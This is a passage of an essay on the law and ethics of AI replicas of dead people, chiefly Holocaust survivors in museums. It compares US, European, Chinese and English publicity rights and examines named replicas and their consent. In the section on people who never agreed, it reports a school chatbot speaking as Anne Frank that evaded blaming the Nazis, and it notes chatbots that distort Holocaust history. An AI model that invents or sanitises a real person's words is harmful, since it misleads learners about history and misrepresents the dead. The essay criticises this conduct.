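| China | Spouse, children and parents; otherwise other close relatives | No fixed term | Most uses of a portrait or voice | News, limited teaching and research, public interest |
| England | Nobody | No such right | None on grounds of likeness alone | Not applicable |

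### American state laws

California had long required consent to put a dead celebrity's face on merchandise or in an advertisement. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) added a separate claim against anyone who, without consent, makes or distributes a replica of a dead person in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording. The minimum award is $10,000, compared with $750 under the older rule. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* explains that the original bill would have covered only replicas related to the work the person did while alive. The final version dropped this limit, so it can apply to a survivor who never acted or sang.

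The new claim's definition of a replica is much like the one in California's law on performers' contracts, so the claim covers a cloned voice reading a new script, but probably not a recorded-answer replica. A maker may still portray the dead person as herself in a documentary or historical work, even with some fiction, unless the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds. A museum that carelessly leaves off a label may therefore be safe from this claim even if visitors mistake the replica for an authentic recording.

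California also requires that the dead person's identity had commercial value when she died or because she died, which would exclude most survivors who never spoke in public. Heirs can't recover damages for anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state. If a survivor left no will or contract, and no spouse, child, grandchild or parent outlived her, the right ends, and a surviving brother would have no say.

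If two children inherit equally and disagree about a replica, the result can depend on a small difference in wording. California requires agreement from holders of more than half of the right, so both children must sign. In Indiana, someone who holds at least half can act when the dead person left no will, so one child could apparently authorise a replica that the other opposes. The child who signed would only have to account for the other's share.

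New York's law is narrower and applies only to people who lived in the state when they died. Ochoa notes in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that a provision outside the main text also limits the law to deaths on or after 29 May 2021. The rule on digital replicas covers only people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living, but the rule on advertising covers anyone whose identity has commercial value.

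New York's latest amendments took effect when the governor signed them on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm MSK. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025), widened the definition of a replica. It also ended a defence that let film-makers use a dead performer's replica without permission if a conspicuous notice in the credits said the heirs had not authorised it. However, the heirs must now show that the film-maker knew the use was unauthorised. The exemption for documentaries and historical works used to apply however much of the work was fiction, but now allows only "some degree of fictionalization".

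Tennessee amended its law in 2024 through the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against simulation as well as copying. Heirs have exclusive control for ten years. After that, they can lose the right if they go two years without using the identity commercially. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes Louisiana's 2022 law as a property right against unauthorised commercial use, including digital replicas, that lasts fifty years.

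Indiana's statute is the most generous to heirs. It requires written consent for a hundred years after death and applies to uses in Indiana, wherever the dead person lived. It also covers people who died long before legislators passed it. Anne Frank died in 1945, so a company that used her likeness to sell something in Indiana could need permission until 2045, assuming somebody still holds the right. California's protection lasts seventy years after death, so in her case it expired in 2015.

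The most important part of the Indiana statute for museums may be its definition of a commercial purpose, which expressly includes fundraising. A charity therefore isn't exempt merely because it makes no profit. Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 32-36-1-2* shows the same definition in the 2026 code.

The statute also exempts books, plays, films, broadcasts, material of political or newsworthy value, and advertisements for any of these. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Indiana* notes that the state's Supreme Court has read the exemption for newsworthy material broadly, and that a federal court has treated video games as literary works. A museum could argue that a replica which answers visitors' questions resembles a video game, though an exhibit with a real person's face is not obviously the same thing.

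Indiana, like California, requires the identity to have commercial value. But the Roadmap reports that the Indiana Supreme Court suggested in a footnote that using someone's identity for a commercial purpose might be enough to show that value. The court noted news coverage connecting the original law to Ryan White, a child whose picture had appeared on trading cards about people with AIDS. If later courts adopt the suggestion, the law could protect an unknown survivor if somebody used her face to raise money.

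### The federal bill

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right for everyone, famous or not. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) says the bill's May 2026 introduction was its fourth in about three years. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before new members take office in January 2027.

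The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026), in the text its sponsors put to the committee, would give heirs control for ten years. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years after the death, by showing authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the preceding two years. A licence would have to be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. While the person was alive, no licence could run for more than ten years, except under some union agreements. Much of the vague, perpetual permission in older release forms would probably not meet these requirements if an institution relied on it to make a replica.

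But the permission might not matter if the institution is an archive. The version before the U.S. Congress excludes nonprofit libraries and archives from liability if they have a public service mission, trained staff, lawfully acquired collections and sufficient public or research access. Accredited nonprofit schools and universities have a narrower exclusion, which covers only activities without any direct or indirect commercial advantage. The exclusion for archives has no such condition. Read literally, it would allow a qualifying archive to make a donation appeal in which a replica of a dead survivor says things the survivor never said, while a university that did the same could be liable. The bill does not mention museums, so a museum would have to show that it, or the part of it that made the replica, qualifies as an archive.

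The bill has separate exclusions for news, commentary, scholarship, satire and historical portrayals. The exclusion for historical portrayals does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part, even if the maker did not mean to deceive anyone. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not by itself be a defence in court, but it might prevent the false impression. According to Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, the bill would also leave in place state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's.

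### Europe, China and England

Under Recital 27, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the personal data of the dead, but member states may make their own rules, as France and Italy have done. Living people who appear in a dead survivor's testimony keep their data protection rights. If the survivor's replica discusses her daughter's illness, the daughter may have a claim.

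From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. For plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works, they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Act defines a deepfake partly by its resemblance to "existing persons", so it is arguable whether the definition covers the dead, although it also includes places and events. Even if it does, the duty is only to tell the audience, so a museum can comply without anyone's permission.

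Germany's image right comes from a statute of 1907. For ten years after a person's death, anyone who publishes or publicly displays their picture needs the consent of the surviving spouse or partner and the children, or of the parents if there is no spouse, partner or child. Pictures from contemporary history are exempt unless publication would harm a legitimate interest of the relatives. A synthetic image can count as a picture of the person if people recognise them in it. German law also protects the dignity of the dead more broadly, with no fixed time limit. The Federal Court of Justice applied this protection in a case about forged Emil Nolde paintings more than thirty years after the painter's death.

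In 2025 the Danish government proposed a more direct rule, a draft amendment to the Copyright Act that would prohibit publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would continue for fifty years after death. Satire and social criticism would still be allowed unless they amounted to seriously harmful misinformation. The draft does not require fame or commercial value, so it would help a survivor who was not a public figure more than California's law does.

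In China, close relatives can sue when someone infringes a dead person's name, portrait, reputation or privacy. The Civil Code sets no time limit on this protection, but in practice it ends when no close relatives remain. The Code permits limited use of already published portraits in classroom teaching, but that permission would not clearly cover making a portrait speak. Since 2023, rules on synthetic media have required services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to obtain separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. This requirement is hard to apply to the dead because it does not specify who should consent for them. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

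England has no general image right even for the living. Data protection law covers only living people, and nobody can bring a libel claim on behalf of the dead. An estate can sometimes use copyright in a recording or the law of passing off, which prevents traders from misrepresenting their goods as connected with someone else's. The advertising industry's code requires marketers to take particular care when referring to the dead, to avoid causing distress. A museum may withdraw an advertisement because of the code, but the code does not give the family ownership of the survivor's image.

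### One survivor in four jurisdictions

Suppose a survivor named Lena lived in Indiana, gave occasional paid lectures and died in 2019. Her son and daughter inherited equally. A museum makes a synthetic clip in which she invites people to buy tickets for an exhibition about the war, and pays to show it on social media in four places. She never agreed to be shown saying things she hadn't said, and neither child has agreed on her behalf.

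In Indiana, the children have a good claim. The clip advertises a service, and Lena's lectures suggest that her identity had commercial value. The museum would reply that the exhibition deals with a topic of public interest and that the statute exempts advertisements for newsworthy material. This defense could succeed because the state's highest court has read the exemption broadly, but it would be a risky basis for a campaign. If the museum loses, it may owe at least $1,000, or triple the actual damages if it knew that it needed consent. The losing side must also pay the winner's legal costs. The museum's position would be worse if the clip asked for donations, because the statute expressly covers fundraising.

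California also requires consent for advertising, but the children would have to register their claim before they could recover damages. They might also have to show that Lena left a publicity right at all. In a dispute over Marilyn Monroe's image, a federal appeals court decided that question under the law of the state where Monroe had lived. Lena passes this test because Indiana recognises such a right. The museum might still argue that its clip is a labelled historical portrayal, or an advertisement for one. This argument is more convincing if the clip promotes a film about Lena than if it sells general admission. A clip that only asks for donations might be easier to defend in California than in Indiana, because California's older rule refers to selling and soliciting purchases, not to fundraising.

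The children have no claim under New York's statute on the dead. Lena died too early for it to apply, lived outside New York, and was not a performer. The museum could therefore run the clip in Manhattan without their consent, as long as it did not mislead the public in some other unlawful way.

In Germany, the museum needs both children's consent until the tenth anniversary of her death, in 2029. It could invoke the exemption for contemporary history, but that exists mainly to inform the public, and people would learn little about the past from a scripted invitation by a dead woman. After the anniversary, the children could object only to something more serious, such as a clip in which she appears to mock other survivors.

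If the museum drops the campaign and shows a similar clip, without the sales pitch, in a free classroom exhibit, it probably no longer needs consent in Indiana, because it isn't selling, advertising or raising money. The children could try the state's older privacy claim for appropriation of a person's likeness, which does not depend on commercial use, but the Roadmap notes that no court has decided whether that claim survives death.

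California's rule on replicas can apply even when nothing is sold. The exhibit would most likely qualify as scholarship or a historical portrayal, particularly if the museum tells students that Lena never spoke these words. If a teacher deliberately presented the clip as real testimony and the students believed it, the exemption for historical portrayals would not apply. New York's statute still gives the children no rights. In Germany, the argument from contemporary history is stronger for the museum than it was for the advertisement, but inventing Lena's testimony could harm the children's legitimate interests, so asking for their consent remains the safer course until 2029.

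Using Lena's replica in a classroom instead of an advertisement strengthens the museum's legal position much more than it strengthens the evidence of what she wanted. She might have enjoyed selling tickets but hated the idea of a machine lecturing to children in her voice. That preference would not change the result under any of these statutes.

### Heirs' control and free expression

Technology companies objected to AB 1836 while the legislature was considering it. In its *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), the trade association CCIA asked legislators to limit liability to uses that cause harm, and to distinguish the developer of an AI system from the people who deploy and use it. The distinction makes sense, since a company that sells general voice software has not chosen to imitate Lena. A harm requirement is harder to apply after death. If the dead can't be harmed, as some philosophers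 think, a law with this requirement would protect only relatives and audiences, and a convincing fake of someone with no family might harm nobody the law recognises.

Historians and film-makers worry about having to pay the estates of people they portray. In *No owning history*, Maurer asks whether producers who dramatise the life of Tony Kiritsis, who became notorious in Indiana in 1977, might have to pay his estate. The text of Indiana's law strongly suggests they would not, because it exempts films and also exempts people whose identity has commercial value only because of a criminal charge or conviction. A small producer might still pay to avoid a lawsuit, especially where the loser must cover the other side's costs.

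The dignity model can also restrict expression. Gründgens's son kept *Mephisto*, a serious novel about collaboration with the Nazis, out of West German bookshops for years because its portrait of his father was unflattering and partly invented. He did not need to show that the book had cost him any money. If relatives could veto any replica that dishonoured the dead, a perpetrator's family could suppress serious work in the same way. California's test is preferable for historical work because it depends on whether the maker passed the work off as authentic, not on whether the family likes it.

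An opposite objection is that publicity rights protect the income from a person's identity, not the person's wishes. Much in the statutes supports this. California and Indiana protect only identities with commercial value. Heirs may sell the right to a stranger, and in California a will that leaves "everything else" to a nephew also gives him this right. Tennessee ends protection if the heirs stop using the identity commercially, so a family that wants no advertisements may lose the power to prevent them. The federal bill has a similar but less strict rule, because keeping a film of the person on sale would count as use. Under that rule, Lena's children could license the original interview and still refuse every replica.

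*A Right to Be Left Dead* accepts that property law should govern replicas of the dead, but criticises New York and Louisiana for applying the same criteria to the dead as to the living. It proposes a right that people could direct in their wills, which would end sooner than most existing rights and depend on whether the person had exploited her identity while alive. These proposals fit celebrities better than survivors. A survivor who spoke at schools for thirty years without taking a fee might not qualify because she had not exploited her identity, though her refusal to make money from her story is good evidence that she would have objected to others doing so.

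Property law gives a survivor one practical way to protect her wishes. She can leave her right of publicity to someone she trusts, or put it in a trust with conditions, as Robin Williams did. A letter saying that no machine should speak for her is much weaker. If Lena had left such a letter but no instructions about the right, her children would still inherit the right in Indiana and could validly license the replica she refused.

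## Replicas of survivors and historical figures in museums and classrooms

Museums have considerable legal freedom in exhibits and lessons, so what happens to a replica often depends on the arrangement between the survivor and the institution. Few of these arrangements are public, but journalists, museums and charities have described the origins of many replicas and where they went next. Survivors who recorded their own answers have often explained why.

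### Survivors who recorded answers to outlast them

Pinchas Gutter, whose replica was the pilot for Dimensions in Testimony, told USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, that he tells his story "for the purpose of improving humanity, if that's possible". *Encountering Pinchas Gutter in Virtual Reality and as a “Hologram”* (2022) adds that he feels an obligation to speak for those who perished. When audiences first tried the pilot, the USC Shoah Foundation announced in *Audiences Interact with Pinchas Gutter in Early New Dimensions in Testimony Pilot* that survivors' replicas would answer questions in museums and classrooms around the world long after the survivors had died.

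People could question Gutter's replica only in museums until April 2021, when the USC Shoah Foundation put it on IWitness, its free website for schools (USC Shoah Foundation, 2021). In a pilot of the classroom version, 400 learners in Johannesburg and Durban questioned the replica, and the Foundation reports that Gutter praised the result. His praise is good evidence that he accepted the move, though it doesn't show that anybody asked him beforehand. Gutter was still living in Toronto in early 2026, so the Foundation can ask him before it moves the replica again.

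Gutter's answers about current events may mislead later visitors. The USC Shoah Foundation's *Oral History Turns Holographic* says visitors would be able to ask him what he thinks about issues in the world today. He answered in the mid-2010s, and a visitor in 2040 may think he is commenting on something else. The interviewers foresaw this problem for simpler questions. When a child asked the replica of another survivor, Adina Sella, how old she was, it played the answer "I was born December 1st, 1935, and so please figure out". The children quickly worked out that she was 81, according to *US museum debuts first 3-D holograms of Holocaust survivors* (2017), an AFP report. Visitors could not update a political opinion in the same way, but a museum could show the date of the recording beside it.

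Aaron Elster's is the best documented case in which the survivor has died. As a boy he escaped from the ghetto in Sokołów, Poland, and hid in an attic for two years. He later became vice president of the Illinois Holocaust Museum. The museum recounts in *Illinois Holocaust Museum & Education Center has a More Visceral Experience* (American Alliance of Museums, 2023) that Elster and two other survivors watched an early demonstration of Gutter's replica on a laptop in its boardroom in 2013. Many people in the field suspected a gimmick, or the "Disney-ification" of the Holocaust, but the survivors said, "This is it. This is what's going to preserve our stories." The museum's staff say this reaction persuaded them to go ahead.

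Elster found the filming hard. He spent a week in Los Angeles answering about 2,000 questions under bright lights, and cried when he first saw the playback. But he was pleased with the finished replica. In JTA's *At this Holocaust museum, you can speak with holograms of survivors*, he said its makers had "created something that's going to live on much after we're gone". He died in 2018, at 85. His replica was still on show in Illinois in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (2026).

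Public sources can establish little more than this about a dead person's consent. Elster saw the technology before he agreed, saw his own replica afterwards and expected it to outlive him. He probably also knew that other institutions might show it, since the museum's chief executive told AFP in 2017 that she planned to license the exhibit to them. However, he was unusual in being an officer of the museum. A survivor who first met the staff on the day of filming would have known much less about their plans.

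Elster also told JTA that survivors feared their pain would be "forgotten or homogenized". A replica that plays clips of him protects him against both. A generative replica trained on hundreds of testimonies might keep people interested in the Holocaust, but it could easily homogenize the survivors' pain. His enthusiasm for the replica that plays clips is therefore weak evidence that he would have accepted a generative one.

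Other survivors gave similar reasons. David Schaecter, the 62nd person to sit for the programme, told Religion News Service that all children, and especially Jewish children, need to know what happened, and that he was "the guy who would like to tell them". Alice Ginsburg, who was deported to Auschwitz at 13, worried that people would forget the Holocaust as they have forgotten the Inquisition. These are reasons to show the recordings to many people for a long time, but not to have replicas say words the survivors never said.

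Betty Grebenschikoff had more reason than most people to trust an archive with later uses of her testimony. She fled Berlin for Shanghai as a child and lost touch with a friend, Ana Maria. In 2020 the two women found each other through testimonies they had each recorded decades earlier, according to the Florida Holocaust Museum's *Dimensions in Testimony*. Grebenschikoff sat for an interactive interview the next year. The reunion shows that a use nobody could have listed on a release form can be very welcome, although in this case the archive did not alter her testimony.

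### How much the institution shapes the answers

Even survivors who record every word themselves don't always choose how they tell their stories. For *Long After Surviving the Nazis, They Use A.I. to Remind the World*, Berger watched the Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York film ten survivors for its own installation. The museum wanted answers of 30 seconds or less, which momentarily distressed some of them. When a volunteer asked Toby Levy where her family had hidden, she began a long account of a barn, eight relatives, and the Polish woman and teenage son who fed them at great risk. The volunteer asked for something very brief. Levy then answered, "The first hiding place was a cellar. The second place was a barn."

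Levy agreed to the change and spoke both versions, so the short answer is hers, but it leaves out the people who risked their lives for her. A visitor can find out about them only by asking another question that one of her 114 clips answers. The installation can also play several survivors' answers in a row. The museum chose this partly so that visitors would not assume that every survivor had been in a concentration camp. The aim is sensible, but it makes a survivor's answer part of a sequence she did not arrange.

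### Sonia Warshawski's replica

Sonia Warshawski survived Majdanek, Auschwitz and Bergen-Belsen, and later told her story to customers at her tailor's shop in a Kansas shopping mall. Her granddaughter Leah Warshawski co-directed *Big Sonia*, a documentary about her. In 2021, at 95, Sonia recorded more than 400 answers for StoryFile. In one, quoted in KSHB's *New exhibit lets you ask Sonia Warshawski questions using tech* (2026), she explains that she speaks because dying prisoners told those around them, "If you make it, tell the world!"

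The Museum of Kansas City opened its exhibit of the replica on 4 September 2025. Her eldest daughter, Regina Kort, introduces it on film, and her granddaughter's company worked on it with StoryFile. In *Big Sonia*, the museum assures visitors that StoryFile did not use AI to alter or generate any answer.

By then a portable version had already toured. In April 2025 the Blue Card, a charity, scheduled appearances at Pace University, City College, John Jay College and Baruch College. Its *Sonia Goes to College* (2025) describes a "hologram box" that searches 455 clips for a suitable answer. The charity has since expanded this into a free two-hour programme. Students watch a 45-minute version of the documentary and question the replica with a moderator's help, filling in surveys before and after. According to its *Innovative Holocaust Education Program*, the Blue Card offers the session to schools,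 synagogues, community centres and businesses. Middlesex College in New Jersey hosted one in March 2026.

No public source shows whether anyone asked Warshawski again before the replica went on tour. The Blue Card's programme page gives her biography and the running order, but no information about permission. Masha Pearl, the charity's executive director, wrote in Newsday that Warshawski was the first survivor to "participate" in the programme and that more would follow. The word "participate" suggests that she cooperated, but it could refer to a conversation in 2025 or only to the filming in 2021. Her family's part in the museum exhibit doesn't show whether she was asked about the tour either, because the museum and the charity run separate projects.

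From what is known about her, Warshawski would probably have agreed. The charity's biography describes her speaking in classrooms, churches, synagogues, theatres and prisons, and telling her story to anyone who would listen. Under Dougherty's account of consent, in which all the reliable evidence counts, a school in New Jersey would probably fall within the permission she gave in 2021. An office is less certain, but she told customers about Auschwitz while she took up their hems, so she might not have minded. The Blue Card had no need to guess, because she was alive, aged 99, when the tour began, and Pearl describes her as living in the Midwest at 100. The charity could have shown her the box, described the venues and filmed her reply, and perhaps it did.

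Hosts' descriptions of the replica have changed more than the replica has. The Blue Card advertises an "AI-powered hologram". Middlesex College (2026) called it "AI-generated", as did a Hebrew school teacher in an endorsement published by the Blue Card (2026). "AI-generated" is wrong, and the error matters to Warshawski because students who hear it may conclude that AI also generated the story about her mother walking to the gas chamber. She agreed to have people hear her own words, and a careless label can make them doubt that the words are hers.

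Accounts also differ on what the system does when asked a question Warshawski never answered. Pearl writes that it pauses, and calls this silence honest. The museum says it plays the closest matching answer. The teacher who endorsed the programme wrote that there did not seem to be a question it could not answer. With fewer than 500 clips, a system that paused whenever it had no suitable answer would probably do so fairly often with a curious class. The two versions may have different settings, or the students may have asked predictable questions after watching the film. A host could find out what the system does by asking it something Warshawski was never asked, such as what she thinks of a recent election.

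### Other replicas on the move

Warshawski's tour is not unusual. Bunk's *Uncanny Testimony* reports that Dimensions in Testimony is in 11 further institutions across three continents. Rose Schindler recorded answers to more than 800 questions over four days. San Diego Jewish World reports that after her death, her son spoke to more than 2,000 students at a school in San Diego, where they could question her replica through a link. His presence does not prove what she wanted, but he could at least object if the students' use of the replica seemed wrong.

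Mark Schonwetter, who survived by hiding in forests and barns, appears in two replicas. He is one of the ten survivors at the Museum of Jewish Heritage, and he told Berger that "in no way are these testimonies artificial". In New Jersey, the Jewish Federation of Greater MetroWest NJ's *StoryFile Experience* offers another recording of him to students, businesses and organisations for $360, and to schools in poor areas for free. The fee may only cover costs. We can infer little about what Schonwetter permitted one institution to do from what he permitted the other, so an outsider would need both contracts to know what he had agreed to.

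In Israel, Zikaron BaSalon, which organises Holocaust remembrance gatherings in people's homes, worked with a company that markets and distributes holograms. All Israel News reports that they first showed the hologram of a survivor named Weinstein in the Dizengoff shopping mall in Tel Aviv, and then in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The shoppers had not chosen to visit a memorial. Some survivors would be delighted to reach people this way, but others would hate to tell strangers in a shopping mall about their murdered parents. Permission to appear in a museum would not show how a survivor felt about appearing in a mall.

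Meta, the owner of Facebook, made *Tell Me, Inge* with StoryFile and several partners, including the World Jewish Congress. Inge Auerbacher, whom the Nazis deported to Theresienstadt when she was seven, recorded the answers. People can ask her questions in a web browser or a virtual-reality headset while animated drawings show scenes from her childhood. The project was meant for a worldwide online audience from the start, so there is less reason to worry that it reaches more people than she agreed to. An artist has to decide what the barracks looked like from a child's height, and Auerbacher can correct the drawings now in a way nobody will be able to later. Meta also sells the headsets, and it is not publicly known whether her agreement lets the company use her likeness to promote them.

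Auerbacher has not let the replica replace her. She was due to answer questions in person beside Warshawski's hologram on the Blue Card's 2025 campus tour.

### People who never agreed

SchoolAI, an American company, offered schools a chatbot that answered pupils as Anne Frank. When the historian Henrik Schönemann asked it in January 2025 who was responsible for her death, it avoided blaming the Nazis and steered him towards learning from the past. Schönemann published the exchange and compared the product to grave-robbing.

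Frank could not have agreed to a chatbot, but she left more evidence of her wishes than most victims did. In 1944 she heard a Dutch minister on the radio ask people to keep their wartime diaries, and she began rewriting hers for publication. She cut passages, improved others and chose false names for the people in hiding with her. She wanted readers and cared a great deal about what they would read. A chatbot that composes her sentences brings her an audience, but it badly violates her wish to decide what that audience reads.

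The evasive answer also misrepresents her. In October 1942 she wrote in the diary that there were no greater enemies on earth than the Germans and the Jews. She was not cautious on this subject, but the chatbot's reply in her name sounds like a company trying not to upset children. Approval from her relatives or from the foundation that holds her copyright would not have made the answer any truer to her.

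Art museums have gone further with generative replicas. Berger contrasts the New York survivors with an AI-generated Vincent van Gogh at the Musée d'Orsay in Paris. Van Gogh died in 1890, and nobody alive knew him. Salvador Dalí died more recently, in 1989, and some people who knew him are still alive. In 2019 the Dalí Museum in St. Petersburg, Florida, opened *Dalí Lives*, in which software put his face on an actor who greeted visitors and offered to take a selfie with them. In 2024 it added *Ask Dalí*, which lets visitors pick up a copy of his lobster telephone and hear generated answers in a clone of his voice.

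The Gala-Salvador Dalí Foundation, which the artist set up himself in 1983, manages the rights to his work and image. It is better for a museum to deal with a body he chose than with a distant heir, but the foundation is still a proxy. Its approval of the 2019 scripts would not cover whatever a language model produces over the telephone in 2026, just as Hanna's consent to clips did not cover a generative replica.

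Few people seem troubled by the Florida replicas of Dalí, and this is reasonable. Dalí spent his life performing a public character, and visitors know they are at a show. A made-up opinion about lobsters from the telephone doesn't harm anyone's understanding of history, but if Anne Frank's chatbot produces an opinion about blame that she never expressed, a pupil may repeat it in an exam and a Holocaust denier may find it useful.

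### The dispute between institutions and their critics

Museums' main argument for filming survivors now is that if they wait for perfect technology, or for ethicists to agree, no survivors will be left to film. About 196,000 survivors remain worldwide, according to Pearl, and most are in their late eighties or nineties. Jack Kliger, who runs the Museum of Jewish Heritage and is a son of survivors, told Berger that he cares about "what your grandchildren's grandchildren will know".

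Proponents also say that replicas work. In the USC Shoah Foundation's survey of the Illinois pilot, more than 95 percent of visitors agreed that the technology helped them connect with Gutter's story. After talking to the replica, students were 68 percent more likely to rate their own critical thinking as above average, but self-ratings are weak evidence that their thinking improved. Both figures come from the organisation that built the exhibit.

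Museum staff in Illinois have noticed that people ask the replica things they would not ask a living survivor, because they aren't afraid of hurting anyone. The museum considers this a strength, and for a shy twelve-year-old it surely is. It is more mixed for the survivor, who in person could refuse a cruel question or let her silence embarrass the person who asked, while her replica can do so only if she recorded a refusal and the software selects it.

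*The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) supplies another argument for museum replicas. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, 18.6 percent of Americans and 12.7 percent of Germans said they had used a chatbot to learn about the Holocaust. These chatbots make mistakes even when users ask ordinary questions in good faith, a problem Makhortykh and a colleague call routine Holocaust distortion. If people are going to ask a machine anyway, a museum's replica may be the best one available. Makhortykh is wary of the technology, but he thinks more responsive avatars of survivors could be worthwhile if institutions develop them responsibly.

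Critics disagree about how much to reject. Pearl, who takes a replica into schools for a living, objects only to generated words. In The Philadelphia Inquirer she argued that survivors decide what to tell and what to withhold, and that this choice is part of the testimony. A system that fills the gaps therefore removes part of the testimony. This seems right, and it explains why even an accurate invention can wrong the survivor. Suppose Warshawski chose never to tell anyone what her mother said to her at Majdanek. A language model might produce something plausible, or even accurate, but it would still override her choice.

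Tehilla Schwartz Altshuler, a law and technology scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, worries more about truth. She has been making a film about her grandmother, who survived Auschwitz. Half of it uses AI images to fill gaps in the real story, and the other half shows the life her grandmother would have had without the Holocaust. The two halves look equally convincing. "If the story can be completed, it can also be rewritten", she says in ynet's *When the last survivor is gone, can AI be trusted*. Her grandmother told her story countless times and wanted people to remember it, but she died in 2021, so Schwartz Altshuler is judging for herself which images her grandmother would have allowed.

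In *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, an essay for Die Zeit, Tobias Ginsburg (2026) rejects AI witnesses as a sacrilege. He was responding to an avatar that Germany's Social Democrats made of a woman the Nazis persecuted. Other institutions are planning AI witnesses too. Someone who holds Ginsburg's view would object to a replica even if the survivor had signed a consent form.

The museums' best evidence is mostly about replicas that play recorded answers, as with Elster's hope of living on, the visitors' survey and the shy twelve-year-old. The critics' best arguments are mostly about replicas that generate answers, which are what worry Pearl, Schönemann and Schwartz Altshuler. A museum can't fairly use survivors' goodwill towards recorded replicas to answer objections to generated ones. The Anne Frank chatbot also doesn't show that there was anything wrong with filming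 Elster.

### Advice on running a replica after it opens

Most of the published advice from memorial bodies concerns false material online rather than permission. In 2024 UNESCO warned that AI could introduce falsehoods into the record of the Holocaust and gradually weaken trust in authentic sources. The Neuengamme concentration camp memorial in Hamburg has raised similar concerns about AI-generated distortion. Todd Presner, a scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who uses computers to study Holocaust testimony, wants the people who build such tools to set ethical guidelines. In The Times of Israel's *Resurrection or distortion?*, he names authenticity, accuracy and knowing where the data and algorithms come from as his main concerns, but a museum could address all three and still make a replica its subject would have refused.

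*When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch* (Hardaker, 2026) offers more specific advice. It appeared in a magazine for museum staff as content sponsored by Ailias AI, which sells conversational replicas of historical figures. The article recommends that each replica have named stewards, that curators keep reviewing it after it opens, and that the museum be open about its interpretive choices. It treats legal permission as only one part of the process, because someone must also decide which historians approve the replica's knowledge, what to do when sources conflict, and how much weight to give the family's version. The replica should also be able to distinguish what is known from what is merely attributed to the person, and say when there isn't enough evidence to answer.

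This is good advice, and a museum could follow it without buying anything. The commercial interest shows in one place, where the article rejects "reducing the encounter to a menu of prerecorded answers" and recommends what it calls governed conversation, meaning speech generated within rules. This may be a matter of taste for Dalí, but Elster agreed to the prerecorded answers, and a vendor's view that they reduce the encounter is no reason to replace them.

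Warshawski's replica shows why a named steward would help. A museum, a charity, a film company and StoryFile have all been involved in it, and StoryFile is now a division of another company, Authentic Interactions. If a teacher notices that the replica gives a badly wrong answer about Majdanek, it isn't obvious whom to contact, or whether a correction in Kansas City would reach the box in New York. One person with the trust of Warshawski's family and the authority to switch off every copy would solve this. That person should not work for the vendor, which would lose business if the copies were switched off. The steward should also check each new venue against what Warshawski said she wanted, since following the advice on accuracy won't ensure that her wishes are met.

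### What case reports can show

Case reports are good evidence that a replica was used and of what a survivor said in public, but poor evidence of private agreements. The table separates these two kinds of information for the main cases.

| Replica | Public evidence that the person agreed | Where it has gone | What would settle the remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinchas Gutter | He recorded the answers and later praised the classroom version | Museums, a school website, South African learners | His agreement with the Foundation, or his own account of it |
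| Aaron Elster | He recorded the answers, approved the result and expected it to outlive him | The Illinois museum, since 2017 | Any terms about other museums and new techniques |
| Sonia Warshawski | She recorded the answers, and relatives helped with the museum exhibit | Campuses, a museum, schools and synagogues | A dated statement from her about the tour |
| Inge Auerbacher | She recorded the answers for an online project | Web browsers and headsets | Her agreement with Meta and StoryFile |
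| Anne Frank chatbot | None | School software | Nothing could now |
| Salvador Dalí | None directly; he created the foundation that manages his rights | One museum, first scripted and then generative | The foundation's licence, and whether it covers generated speech |

The reports are also skewed towards survivors who were happy with their replicas. The museum introduced journalists to Elster, who was proud of his. A survivor who refused to be filmed, or who disliked the result and asked the archive to keep it from public view, would not have been beside her hologram on opening day. Much of what is known about Warshawski's tour comes from the charity that runs it. The warm quotations therefore show that some survivors were glad to take part, but not how many others would have been.

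Silence about permission also does not show that nobody gave it. If the Blue Card had telephoned Warshawski in early 2025 and she had agreed to every campus on the list, the press release could have read the same. Museums and charities could easily remove this uncertainty without publishing a contract, by adding a sentence to the label saying when the survivor last agreed and to what.

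## Replicas of the dead in advertising, politics and court

Museums mostly make replicas to teach visitors. Companies, political parties, campaigners and grieving relatives usually make them to get the audience to act, for example by buying a product, supporting a law or imposing a longer sentence. In three recent cases, the dead person's family approved or made the replica, so these cases help show how far a family's approval resolves questions about consent.

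### Jeanette Wolff and the Social Democrats

In May 2026 the parliamentary group of the SPD, Germany's Social Democratic party, published an AI video in which Jeanette Wolff, who died in 1976, appears to tell her own story. Wolff was a Jewish Social Democrat from Bocholt, in western Germany. The Nazis deported her and her family to Riga in 1942. She survived the camps, but her husband and two of her three daughters did not. She sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, from 1952 to 1961.

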